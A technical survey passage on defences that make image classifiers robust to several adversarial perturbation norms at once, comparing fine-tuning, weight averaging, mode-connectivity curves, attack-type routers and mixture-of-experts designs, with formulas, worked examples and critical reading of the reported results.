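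The shortcut stops working when the ℓ2 budget lies outside the hull, as on MNIST, where the hull reaches about 1.7 and the ℓ2 budget is 2. E-AT from random weights averaged 56.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, compared with 65.7% for SAT, which does train on ℓ2. Croce and Hein avoided this problem by starting from an ℓ2 specialist and raising the training budgets to ε∞ = 0.33 and ε1 = 14, which extends the hull past 2. After five epochs, average union accuracy was 56.2%, compared with 53.9% for SAT.

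Three epochs of E-AT on the ResNet-18 took about eight minutes on one graphics processor, whereas 80 epochs of MAX from random weights would take over ten hours at the measured speed. Training the specialist first, if necessary, adds about three and a half hours, but the total is still much less than for MAX. For large networks, this saving determines whether the experiment is practical. One epoch of adversarial training for a WideResNet-70-16 took 6,100 seconds, or over 10,000 with extra training images.

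### How much of the first norm survives

Fine-tuning a single-norm model loses some accuracy on the norm it was first trained on. In the strongest model that Croce and Hein fine-tuned, a WideResNet-70-16, accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks fell from 65.6% to 54.3%, while union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%. They believed this was the best union accuracy reported so far.

Fine-tuning a network only on a new norm can overwrite the weights that made it robust to the old one. Three epochs on ℓ1 attacks alone brought the same WideResNet to 70.2% accuracy under ℓ1 but cut its ℓ∞ accuracy to 33.9%. An ℓ1-trained ResNet-18 fine-tuned only on ℓ∞ attacks dropped from 60.3% to 25.4% under ℓ1. E-AT avoids most of this loss by fine-tuning on both norms.

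The remaining loss of ℓ∞ robustness looks like the ordinary trade-off between norms and probably isn't due to forgetting. A ResNet-18 trained with E-AT from random weights, which had no earlier robustness to forget, scored 43.0% under ℓ∞ attacks, close to the fine-tuned model's 44.3% and below the specialist's 48.1%. Fine-tuning for fifteen epochs didn't close the gap to the specialist: ℓ∞ accuracy was 44.9%, although clean accuracy had risen to 84.6%, slightly above the original network's 83.7%.

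### RAMP: keeping the same images safe under both norms

Much of the ℓ∞ robustness disappears within the first epoch of fine-tuning. Jiang and Singh designed *RAMP* to preserve more of it. The method focuses on the two norms that conflict most, which they take to be ℓ∞ and ℓ1 at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets.

Their rule for finding this pair is to choose the two balls with the largest volumes, but as stated it would give ℓ∞ and ℓ2, not ℓ∞ and ℓ1. In 3,072 dimensions, the ℓ1 ball of radius 12 has the smallest volume of the three and would need a radius of about 21 to match the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. The hull result and the low accuracy of each specialist under the other's attack are better reasons for picking ℓ∞ and ℓ1.

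For every training image, RAMP runs both attacks and adds two losses. One is the MAX loss, the higher of the two cross-entropies. The other is a pairing loss, which applies only to the n images that the network still classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\max} + \lambda\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i}\sum_{j} P^{\infty}_{ij}\,\ln\frac{P^{\infty}_{ij}}{P^{1}_{ij}}.$$

P∞ and P¹ are the probabilities that the network gives to class j for the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 versions of image i. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they separate. (The method's name for this is logit pairing, after the raw class scores that determine the probabilities.)

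In a two-class problem, a network might give "cat" a probability of 0.7 on the ℓ∞ version of a cat image and 0.4 on the ℓ1 version. The MAX loss is −ln 0.4 = 0.92. The divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) = 0.18. With λ = 0.5, the setting for fine-tuning, the total loss is 1.01. If the network had misclassified the ℓ∞ version, the pairing loss would have left this image out, since there would be no correct prediction to copy.

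When training from random weights, RAMP also uses gradient projection, the step that CURE applies to certified training. In each epoch, the program trains one copy of the current network on clean images and another on attacked ones, then compares the resulting weight changes layer by layer. If gₙ and gₐ are the clean and adversarial changes to one layer, that layer moves by

$$\tfrac12\, g_a + \tfrac12\max\big(0,\cos(g_n,g_a)\big)\, g_n .$$

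For gₐ = (1, 0) and gₙ = (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6 and the layer moves by (0.68, 0.24). If the clean change pointed against the adversarial one, the program would discard it. In training against ℓ∞ alone, gradient projection gave a modest benefit, raising clean accuracy from 84.2% to 84.5% and ℓ∞ accuracy from 47.4% to 48.3%.

The next table compares methods for fine-tuning models first trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. The ResNet-18 results for MSD and E-AT come from Croce and Hein, and the rest come from Jiang and Singh.

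| Starting model | Method | Union | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | MSD | 42.6% | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% |
| | E-AT | 42.2% | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% |
| | RAMP | 43.1% | 81.1% | 45.4% | 66.1% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | E-AT | 51.6% | 89.6% | 54.4% | 76.7% | 58.0% |
| | RAMP | 53.3% | 90.6% | 54.7% | 74.6% | 57.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | E-AT | 17.8% | 58.2% | 26.9% | 39.5% | 18.8% |
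| | RAMP | 20.9% | 55.6% | 25.1% | 38.3% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | E-AT | 23.4% | 68.4% | 38.1% | 51.8% | 23.8% |
| | RAMP | 29.1% | 66.0% | 35.7% | 50.2% | 30.0% |

The WideResNet-70-16 rows are the best evidence that the pairing works as intended. RAMP and E-AT have almost the same ℓ∞ and ℓ1 accuracies there, but RAMP's union accuracy is 1.7 points higher. The images RAMP classifies correctly under one attack must therefore overlap more with those it classifies correctly under the other. On ImageNet, RAMP's gain comes instead from higher ℓ1 accuracy, since ℓ1 accuracy is what limits union accuracy there, and RAMP loses more ℓ∞ accuracy than E-AT does.

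The size of RAMP's advantage is uncertain. On the ResNet-18, RAMP beats MSD by half a point, with standard deviations of 0.2 for both. On ImageNet, Jiang and Singh measured union accuracies for E-AT of 17.8% with a ResNet-50 and 23.4% with an XCiT-S. Croce and Hein had reported 21.7% and 26.7% for E-AT on what appear to be the same two models. Different test images and attacks may explain the gap, but Croce and Hein's ResNet-50 figure for E-AT is higher than RAMP's 20.9%.

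RAMP also has no clear lead when training starts from random weights. On a ResNet-18, its best setting reached 44.6%, compared with 44.0% for MAX, a difference about as large as the variation between runs of each method. On a WideResNet-28-10, RAMP's best result was 45.8%, lower than the 46.4% for E-AT and 47.4% for MAX that Croce and Hein reported. Jiang and Singh got only 44.0% from their own implementation of E-AT, so the two sets of experiments evidently differ in more than the method.

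RAMP does better than E-AT when the ℓ2 budget is large. With ε2 = 1.5, its selection rule switches to the ℓ2–ℓ∞ pair, and fine-tuning gives a union accuracy of 36.9%, compared with 31.5% for E-AT. MAX, which needs no such rule, reaches 36.6%. Croce and Hein's own condition rules out E-AT in this case, because 1.5 is far beyond the hull. On one processor, an epoch for the ResNet-18 took 78 seconds with E-AT, 157 with RAMP and 219 with MAX.

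### Averaging the weights of several specialists

Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, combined specialists with no joint training at all. A model soup is a single network whose weights are a weighted average of the weights of several others:

$$\theta^{w} = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

This differs from averaging the networks' predictions, which would mean running all of them on every image.

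Averaging makes sense only if weights in the same position have the same function in each network. In one network the first hidden unit may respond to wheels and the second to fur, while in another it is the other way round. Their average has two units that each respond weakly to both. Croce and colleagues avoid this by deriving all the specialists from the same network. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 against one norm for 200 epochs, then fine-tuned a separate copy against each of the other norms for ten epochs.

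Shifting weight from the ℓ∞ network to its ℓ1 copy gradually lowers ℓ∞ accuracy and raises ℓ1 accuracy. The user can therefore choose any balance along this path without further training, whereas MAX or SAT would need a new training run for each balance. The original specialist also remains available, so forgetting does no permanent harm. To cover another perturbation type, one fine-tunes another copy and adds it to the average. (A later section looks at networks that keep training as new attacks appear.)

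The soups are less robust to the union than jointly trained networks. The best one reached 42.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.2% for MAX. It combined only the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 networks, which is consistent with the reasoning behind E-AT. Soups of neighbouring norms, such as ℓ2 and ℓ∞, did about as well as MAX and SAT on the same pair, but soups of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 did worse. Nobody attacks the averaged network during training, so training doesn't correct any weakness the averaging introduces. This may matter most when the two specialists have little in common.

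Some soups were more accurate than a specialist on the norm the specialist was trained for. On CIFAR-10, a soup of 90% ℓ∞ network and 10% ℓ2 copy had higher ℓ∞ accuracy than the ℓ∞ network itself. On ImageNet, the best soup extrapolated away from the ℓ2 copy, giving the ℓ∞ network a weight above 1 and the ℓ2 copy a negative weight.

### Training a curve between two specialists

Two networks trained separately usually have no useful straight line between them, but a curve may exist. Mode connectivity is the finding that a simple curve of networks with consistently low loss can often join two trained networks. Wang, Li and Liu (2023), in *Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense*, adapted the idea to several norms. Their curve is

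$$\theta(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\omega + t^2\,\theta_2, \qquad 0\le t\le 1,$$

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two specialists, which stay fixed, and ω is a third set of weights that bends the curve. Each t gives a complete network. At t = 0 it is the first specialist, at t = 1 the second, and at t = 0.5 it is a quarter of each specialist plus half of ω.

For each batch, the training program draws a random t, computes the weights θ(t), uses MSD steps to perturb the images against that network, and updates ω to lower the loss. The networks along the curve need this attack to become robust. When Wang and colleagues instead trained a curve between an ℓ∞ and an ℓ2 specialist on clean images, the networks along it had low robust accuracy under both norms, although each specialist was robust under its own norm.

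Training a curve with MSD for 50 epochs gave a best point with 48.19% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 48.63% under ℓ2 attacks. A network trained with MSD on the same two norms scored 48.57% and 45.92%. Some networks on a curve between an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 specialist also had a higher minimum accuracy across the two attacks than either specialist. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* trains a curve between the same two kinds of specialist, using whichever of the two perturbations is worse at each step of the attack. A later section describes a mixture of experts built from such a curve.

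For three norms, Wang and colleagues repeat the procedure. They connect the ℓ1 specialist to each of the other two with a curve, take a good network from each curve, train one further against ℓ∞ and the other against ℓ2, and then connect those two. The best network on the final curve had a union accuracy of 41.47%, compared with 38.35% for MSD. It lies at t = 0.93 and takes 86% of its weight from one end of the curve and 13% from ω, so a good network can lie close to an end.

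This comparison is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues tested with PGD, which is less thorough than AutoAttack, and set the ℓ2 budget to 1. Most of their method's advantage comes from ℓ∞ accuracy, where their MSD network scored only 40.14%. Croce and Hein measured 43.1% for Maini and colleagues' original MSD network, using stronger attacks but a different architecture. One row of the published results also contains an error, because it gives an ℓ∞ specialist a union accuracy of 21.85%, and union accuracy can't be higher than the network's ℓ1 accuracy, which is listed as 16.61%.

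Building curves does not reduce the amount of training. The three-norm procedure trains three specialists, two curves, two further networks and a last curve for 50 epochs each, 400 in total, although some runs can be done in parallel. A shorter version fine-tunes one ℓ∞ specialist for five epochs to get the ℓ2 and ℓ1 networks that the first curves need. It reached a similar union accuracy of 42.03%, which suggests that the ends of a curve need not come from separate full training runs.

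### Networks that learn from one another

In knowledge distillation, one network (the student) learns to reproduce the class probabilities of another (the teacher). If the teacher gives an attacked picture of a cat 0.70 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and 0.05 for "truck", the student learns the correct answer and also that the picture looks more like a dog than a truck. Because the student copies predictions and not weights, the two networks don't have to be trained from the same starting weights.

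The teacher is usually a fixed, already trained network. In *Mutual Adversarial Training*, Liu, Lau and colleagues (2021) instead train several networks together and let them share what they learn from adversarial examples. They report accuracy gains of up to 13.1% over adversarial-training baselines against the union of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. Training several networks takes more compute than training one, so the method can save compute only at deployment, where one of them is enough.

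How impressive the 13.1-point gain is depends on the baseline. Among Croce and Hein's ResNet-18 networks, the best specialist has a union accuracy of 23.1%, so the gain would raise it to 36.2%, still below every union method. The same gain over AVG's 40.1% would put a ResNet-18 at about 53%, level with the best fine-tuned WideResNet-70-16.

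## How does a router choose between complete robust models?

A single network trained against several norms is usually less robust to each norm than a specialist trained for that norm alone. Keeping the specialists as separate networks could avoid this loss if the system can choose the right one for each image. Tramèr and Boneh point out that earlier work on MNIST had produced a strong model for each perturbation type they studied, but no single classifier resisted them all. They also warn that simply combining two specialists may produce an ensemble that resists neither type.

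### Why averaging fails

The simplest ensemble runs both specialists and averages their probabilities. The invented numbers below are the probabilities each specialist gives to "cat" for a picture of a cat, where the only other class is "dog".

| Version of the picture | ℓ∞ specialist | ℓ1 specialist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| After an ℓ∞ attack | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
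| After an ℓ1 attack | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Each specialist withstands its own attack, but the average of their predictions is wrong under both attacks. A robust specialist only has to rank the correct class first, and a probability of 0.51 would be enough. Nothing limits the other specialist's confidence in a wrong class, so it can outweigh the correct specialist in the average.

Changing the weights doesn't help as long as they are the same for every image. Let w be the weight on the ℓ∞ specialist. The ensemble survives the ℓ∞ attack if

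$$0.70\,w + 0.10\,(1-w) > 0.5, \quad\text{that is, } w > 0.67,$$

and it survives the ℓ1 attack if

$$0.05\,w + 0.75\,(1-w) > 0.5, \quad\text{that is, } w < 0.36.$$

No fixed w satisfies both. A majority vote among three specialists has a similar weakness, because an ℓ1 attacker needs only one change that fools both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 specialists. When attacked separately, Croce and Hein's ℓ∞ and ℓ2 WideResNet specialists withstood ℓ1 attacks on 9.1% and 36.1% of images.

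The router therefore has to compute the weights from the image. It receives only the perturbed image, not the perturbation itself, so it can identify the attack type only if the attack leaves a recognisable trace. In the artificial task behind Theorem 1, both attacks produce the same distribution of inputs, so there is no such trace and a router would identify the type correctly only half the time, by chance.

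Averaging two scores does no better on that task. With 10,000 weak features of mean 0.03·y, one score can be the strong feature and the other the sum of the weak features divided by 300. Each score alone classifies at least 99.9% of inputs correctly under the attack it resists. Their average classifies about 43% correctly under an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.06 and 50% under an ℓ1 attack of size 2.

### PROTECTOR: identify the attack, then pick the specialist

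Perturbation types may be easier for a router to tell apart in photographs. An ℓ∞ attack typically adds faint noise everywhere, while an ℓ1 attack changes a few pixels by a large amount. Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a defence on this difference in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*. They show on their own toy task that different perturbation types can produce distinguishable distributions, and support this with experiments on several ℓp attacks and on common corruptions such as blur. Since the types are indistinguishable in Tramèr and Boneh's task, how well a router can work depends on the data and the perturbation budgets.

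PROTECTOR has two stages. First, a classifier predicts which type of attack produced the image. The system then sends the image to the specialist for that type and uses its prediction as the final output. This is top-1 routing between complete networks. Training data for the first stage is easy to get, because whoever runs an attack knows its type and can label the resulting image.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PROTECTOR beat earlier defences based on adversarial training by over 5% against the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. It also showed large gains against a broader set that included spatial attacks, which distort the image's geometry, and recolouring attacks.

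Croce and Hein's retrained networks suggest how large such a gain could be. If a router always identified the perturbation type correctly, it would send each attacked input to the network trained against that type. With their WideResNets, accuracy would then be 52.0% under ℓ∞, 70.9% under ℓ2 and 61.6% under ℓ1, so union accuracy could be at most 52.0%. MAX, the best of the jointly trained networks, reached 47.4%. Perfect routing would therefore add at most 4.6 points, less than the gain reported for PROTECTOR.

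The two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different networks and attacks. A weaker baseline or attack could widen the gap. PROTECTOR's designers also argue that an attacker has to fool the type classifier and the specialist at once, which could make the pipeline harder to break than a specialist alone. A later section tests that argument. MNIST leaves much more room for a router to help, since Tramèr and Boneh's weakest specialist there was about 19 points better on its own norm than their MAX network was on the union.

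### How accurate must the router be?

The same WideResNet figures show what routing mistakes cost. Suppose the router sends a share e of the images to the wrong one of two specialists, at random. Accuracy is then

$$\text{under } \ell_\infty:\ 52.0 - 21.3\,e, \qquad \text{under } \ell_1:\ 61.6 - 52.5\,e,$$

in percent, because the ℓ1 specialist scores 30.7% under ℓ∞ attacks and the ℓ∞ specialist 9.1% under ℓ1 attacks. With one mistake in ten, the system scores 49.9% and 56.4%. The MAX network, which needs no router, scores 48.4% and 50.2%. The router loses its advantage under ℓ∞ at an error rate of about 17%, and under ℓ1 at about 22%.

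Random mistakes are the mild case, because an attacker will look for the images and perturbations that cause them.

The choice matters less on unaltered images. Even if the router sent all of them to the least accurate of the three specialists, clean accuracy would be 82.6%, compared with 79.9% for MAX.

How well a classifier can identify attack types depends on the types and on the amount of training data. *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks* introduces SimCat, a detector designed to need very little data. With 25 ImageNet examples of each type, SimCat distinguished eight attack types with just over 40% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

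That accuracy would be far too low if every confusion sent an image to the wrong specialist, but some confusions are harmless. Two of the eight types were PGD under ℓ2 and Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, and an ℓ2 specialist is right for both. Two others limited the change by a learned measure of visual similarity and could also share a specialist. A router trained on thousands of examples of three norms has an easier task, so SimCat's figure is weak evidence of the best accuracy possible.

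### MoRE: blending the experts

*Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* uses soft routing instead of a hard choice. Earlier ensemble defences encouraged their members to differ from one another, mostly to resist several attack algorithms or attacks transferred from another model, within a single perturbation type. MoRE's designers believed it was the first ensemble to use adversarial training against different perturbation types.

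The experts are ResNet-18 networks of three kinds:

- One expert trains on ordinary images.
- Four experts train adversarially, two against ℓ2 (with budgets of 0.5 and 1.0) and two against ℓ∞ (6/255 and 8/255).
- Four weather experts train on pictures with artificial fog or snow, at two strengths each.

The gate is another ResNet-18, with one output per expert instead of one per class, and its softmax weights blend the experts' outputs.

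A softmax never gives an expert a weight of exactly zero, so the clean expert always affects the output even though it has no robustness. Suppose the experts output raw class scores. The robust experts have a combined weight of 0.95 and score "cat" above "dog" by 0.8 on average. The clean expert has the remaining weight of 0.05, and an attack makes it score "dog" above "cat" by 20. The mixture then predicts "dog", since 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.24. If the experts output probabilities instead, the clean expert could shift the result by at most 0.05, and "cat" would win. A mixture of raw scores therefore needs either a very small weight on a fragile expert or some way to shrink that expert's scores.

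MoRE's second training stage can do both. After training the experts separately, the designers froze everything except the gate and the last fully connected layer of each expert. That last layer has about 5,000 weights, out of roughly 11 million in a ResNet-18. They then trained the mixture adversarially as one model:

1. Take a batch of clean images and choose the next attack in the rotation, for instance ℓ2.
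2. Run PGD against the complete mixture, so that the gradient passes through the gate as well as the experts.
3. Update the gate and the last layers to lower the loss on the attacked images.
4. Repeat with the next attack.

Like SAT, this training uses one type of attack at a time. Training on attacks against the whole system is meant to prevent gradient masking, and it also trains the gate on images that PGD has altered to exploit its weights. A classifier trained only to identify attacks on separate specialists would not be trained on such images. To add a perturbation type, one trains another expert and repeats the short second stage, leaving the bodies of the old experts unchanged.

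### What MoRE gains on CIFAR-10

The first comparison covers five experts and leaves out weather. Each network in the table is a ResNet-18 or, for MoRE, a mixture of ResNet-18s. The budgets are ε2 = 1.0 and ε∞ = 8/255. DeepFool is a gradient attack that looks for a small change that moves the input across the nearest decision boundary, and RayS is a black-box attack that uses only the predicted classes.

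| Test | ℓ2 specialist | ℓ∞ specialist | MAX | AVG | MSD | MoRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.73% | 81.28% | 69.96% | 71.87% | 76.21% | 81.75% |
| ℓ2, PGD | 47.97% | 35.57% | 44.13% | 43.21% | 43.92% | 48.75% |
| ℓ∞, PGD | 39.29% | 48.01% | 42.43% | 40.30% | 42.83% | 41.95% |
| ℓ2, DeepFool | 56.40% | 46.00% | 50.80% | 49.50% | 51.20% | 52.50% |
| ℓ∞, DeepFool | 53.40% | 54.80% | 49.50% | 49.00% | 50.20% | 50.60% |
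| ℓ2, RayS | 54.40% | 53.80% | 51.67% | 54.50% | 44.73% | 59.50% |
| ℓ∞, RayS | 40.00% | 46.50% | 43.40% | 43.21% | 41.11% | 46.20% |

MoRE's clean accuracy is 5.5 points higher than MSD's. Under ℓ2 PGD, its accuracy is 4.8 points higher than MSD's and slightly higher than that of its own ℓ2 specialist. Under ℓ∞ PGD, it is 0.9 points below MSD, 0.5 below MAX, and 6.1 below its own ℓ∞ specialist. The gate evidently doesn't route ℓ∞-attacked images cleanly to the ℓ∞ experts.

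The clean expert adds little to the mixture's accuracy on unaltered images. Alone it classifies 95.25% of them correctly, but the mixture classifies only 81.75% correctly, about the same as either specialist. A likely reason is that an image attacked within these budgets still looks almost clean. If the gate gave the clean expert a large weight on clean images, an attacker could perturb one of those images slightly and exploit an expert whose accuracy under PGD is 0%. Adversarial training would then reduce that weight, which would remove most of the extra clean accuracy.

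The largest gain over a baseline, 14.8 points over MSD under the ℓ2 version of RayS, is also the least convincing. RayS is an ℓ∞ attack. MoRE's designers added a projection step to keep its perturbations within an ℓ2 budget, and the modified attack was weaker than ℓ2 PGD against every one of these networks. The RayS results are some evidence against gradient masking in MoRE, because this gradient-free attack never beats PGD against MoRE, whereas it did against the ℓ∞ specialist on MNIST. This is only a partial check, since a gradient-free attack could also fail because it is too weak.

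MoRE's table doesn't report union accuracy. The PGD results give only upper bounds on it, 41.95% for MoRE and 42.83% for MSD, so they don't show which system is better on that measure. The table also has no AutoAttack results, and ℓ1 is missing from both the experts and the tests. That omission matters because ℓ1 and ℓ∞ specialists have the least in common, so routing between them could help or hurt the most.

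The baselines are weak in two ways. Each is a single ResNet-18, while MoRE with five experts and a gate has about six times as many parameters, and the comparison includes no single network of that size. The baselines' clean accuracies are also low. In Croce and Hein's fine-tuning experiments, a single ResNet-18 trained further with MSD reached 82.2% on clean images and 44.9% under the ℓ∞ version of AutoAttack, a stronger test than PGD. The comparison is not exact, because they used a smaller ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which raises both accuracies. But it suggests that much of MoRE's lead in clean accuracy comes from how the baselines were trained.

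### Adding fog and snow

With all nine experts, MoRE also covers weather. MSD can't be used in this setting because its steps and projections require norm balls, and fog has none. MAX and AVG can include any perturbation that a program can generate.

| Network | Clean | ℓ2, PGD | ℓ∞, PGD | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.25% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 40.34% | 32.07% |
| Fog specialist | 87.57% | 0.15% | 0.17% | 88.44% | 48.56% |
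| Snow specialist | 80.84% | 0.30% | 0.28% | 61.51% | 82.69% |
| MAX, all types | 69.88% | 37.85% | 37.40% | 60.75% | 53.04% |
| AVG, all types | 66.20% | 33.59% | 31.04% | 59.43% | 49.60% |
| MoRE, all types | 83.12% | 47.03% | 40.86% | 65.21% | 61.97% |

MoRE leads both union methods in every column. Its main advantage is how little accuracy it loses when perturbation types are added. Adding weather lowered its accuracy under PGD by 1.7 points for ℓ2 and 1.1 for ℓ∞, while MAX lost 6.3 and 5.0 points and AVG lost more than nine on each. MoRE adds new experts for a new type, whereas MAX and AVG have to fit it into the same ResNet-18. But under ℓ∞ DeepFool, MoRE's accuracy fell from 50.6% to 45.5%, below MAX's 48.4%.

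The weather results also show how far the gate is from an ideal router. MoRE scores 65.2% on fog, but its fog expert alone scores 88.4%, and the corresponding gap on snow is 20.7 points. No attacker tuned these pictures to mislead the gate. The weather generator applies fog of a set thickness and brightness, which a person would recognise at once. A gate that sent foggy pictures to the fog expert would recover most of the 23-point gap on fog.

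Adversarial training may stop the gate from giving weight to the fog expert. That expert has no defence against PGD, so any weight it receives creates a vulnerability, which the second training stage penalises. The gate may also be bad at recognising fog after training built around ℓp attacks. Comparing its average weights on foggy, clean and attacked images would distinguish the two explanations. If the first explanation is right, the problem is inherent in the design, because every fragile expert added to handle ordinary conditions makes the mixture easier to attack.

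### Gated batch normalisation

MoRE stores and runs a whole network for each expert. Gated batch normalisation (2020) shares almost all the weights and switches only the normalisation layers.

Batch normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network on a steady scale. Each layer produces many channels, each a map of how strongly one learned pattern appears across the picture. For each channel, batch normalisation subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The mean and standard deviation come from the current batch during training and from stored averages at test time.

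Different types of attack shift these statistics differently, so a single stored average suits none of them well. Suppose a channel has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.5 on clean images, but mean 1.4 and standard deviation 0.8 on ℓ∞-attacked ones. A value of 2.2 in an attacked image is one standard deviation above the mean for such images, so it should be normalised to 1. Normalising with the clean statistics gives (2.2 − 1.0)/0.5 = 2.4 instead, so the next layer receives a much stronger signal.

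A gated layer keeps a separate branch of statistics for each perturbation type. During training, the attack that produced each image is known, so the layer can use the matching branch. At test time the type is unknown, so a small gating network estimates it from the features and weights the branches accordingly. All perturbation types share the same convolutions, which hold nearly all the parameters.

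This means the experts add very little to the model's size. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 4,800 normalised channels with four stored numbers each, so one extra branch in every layer adds 19,200 numbers, under 0.2% of the network, not counting the gating networks.

Sharing the convolutions also limits what a branch can do. A branch can turn a channel up or down, which may be enough to shift the network's reliance from many weak patterns to a few strong ones, but it can't detect a pattern that no shared filter responds to. If resisting ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks takes different filters, as Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task suggests it might, the two kinds of robustness still compete for the same convolutional weights. As with PROTECTOR, an attacker can try to falsify at test time the labels used in training, so a fair test has to attack the gate and the classifier together.

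## How do experts inside one network share the work?

Experts inside one network share most of its weights, and designs differ in which weights are specific to each expert. Gated batch normalisation gives each perturbation type its own normalisation statistics but uses the same convolutions for all of them. Two designs from 2026, *RoME* and Robust CurveMoE, give each expert more weights of its own.

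### Rescaling the channels

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, tested whether perturbation types differ in their normalisation statistics. They gave one network four sets of normalisation layers, one set each for clean, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ images, and the stored means and variances were clearly different.

A separate loss trains each gate to predict those four labels, and the convolutions never train on an image that a gate has mislabelled. Liu and colleagues report gains of 10–20% over earlier multi-norm defences on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Their ℓ1 tests predate the ℓ1 version of AutoAttack, so the ℓ1 part of the gain may be overstated.

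Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, also rescale channels, but according to the attacker's budget and not the norm. If F(x) is the output of a shared layer, the next layer receives

$$(1+\Gamma(\varepsilon))\odot F(x) + B(\varepsilon),$$

where a small extra network computes one Γ and one B per channel from ε. With Γ = −0.25 and B = 0.1, for example, a channel value of 2.0 becomes 1.6. The addition increases the number of parameters by 4.6%. During training, the program draws ε at random, attacks within that budget, and gives the network the same ε.

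On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 of this kind scored 93.9% on clean images and 45.2% under PGD at 8/255, while a network trained only at 8/255 scored 84.1% and 43.1%. But the conditional network gets its two scores at different values of ε, and it doesn't estimate ε from the image. A defender who can't tell whether an image has been attacked has to pick one value for all images. The method also did much worse than the specialist in one setting, Tiny-ImageNet with a WideResNet-28-10, where it scored 21.8% at 8/255 and the specialist scored 39.6%.

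Hou and Liu's comparison includes *MoRE*, which does have a gate. *MoRE* has five times the parameters of a single ResNet-18, but it was less accurate than the network trained at 8/255 at every perturbation budget except zero, so separate experts evidently don't guarantee a gain.

### Experts that learn the same thing

Ordinary adversarial training works poorly on mixtures even with only one perturbation type. *Robust Mixture of Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) treats the robustness of routers and of experts as separate problems and trains the two to support each other. This raised robust accuracy by 1 to 4 points over adversarial training of an ordinary network. According to *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025), the experts are the weakest component, because training on the mixture's output can leave individual experts vulnerable.

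With several perturbation types, the experts also have to differ from one another, and the router has to distinguish the types. Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) report in *RoME* that a plain mixture fails at both. Its experts redundantly learn features useful against every type and do not learn the ones specific to each. Its gates route all types in nearly the same way, which Kim and colleagues call threat-agnostic routing.

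The two failures can sustain each other. If the gate sends the same mix of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ images to every expert, the experts all train on the same task, and training doesn't push them to become different. If the experts are all alike, the choice between them doesn't affect the loss, so the gate gets no signal to improve.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022) gave earlier evidence of redundant experts. In its experiments, attacks often changed which experts a model used, but the model's predictions stayed relatively stable, probably because the experts had learned similar functions. This redundancy gives some protection to a mixture facing one type of attack, since a wrong routing decision does little harm. The paper also shows that the output can be more sensitive to small changes when two very different experts have nearly equal routing weights. A multi-norm mixture needs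 experts that differ, so some of that risk is unavoidable.

Counting how often a model uses each expert doesn't show whether it sends different attacks to different experts. *FaceMoE* (2026), a face-recognition model with three experts, sends between 32.6% and 34.6% of its image patches to each expert under three gradient attacks. Its designers take this as a sign of stable routing, but two attacks could send different patches to each expert and still produce the same totals. Routing that stayed the same under every attack would help face recognition but would be a failure in a multi-norm defence.

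### RoME: low-rank experts on a shared backbone

*RoME* reduces the redundancy by changing what an expert is. Each expert is a low-rank addition to a shared backbone, which can be written for a single layer as

$$h = Wx + \sum_k g_k(x)\, B_k A_k x.$$

W is the shared weight matrix, gₖ(x) is the gate's weight for expert k, and BₖAₖ is the expert. Bₖ is tall and narrow and Aₖ is short and wide, so their product is the same size as W, but the two together have far fewer entries. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, W has 262,144 entries, while Bₖ and Aₖ for an expert of rank 8 have 2 × 512 × 8 = 8,192, about 3% as many.

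A two-by-two example shows how this separates shared from specific features. Suppose the best weights against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks are

$$W_\infty=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\2&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In a plain mixture, both experts have to learn the first column, although it is the same for both. With a backbone, W can hold the average of the two matrices, whose columns are (4, 2) and (2, 2). The ℓ1 expert then only has to add (1, −1) to the second column, and the ℓ∞ expert only has to subtract it. Each update has rank one. The low rank limits how far an expert can depart from the backbone, so the design works best if the perturbation types need mostly the same features.

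In threat-agnostic routing, the gate's weights do not depend on the attack. If they were the same for every image, the sum in the formula would be one fixed matrix, and the whole mixture would reduce to a single ordinary layer. If they vary with the subject of the picture, the experts may specialise in subjects such as cats and trucks, but no path through the network is specific to a perturbation type.

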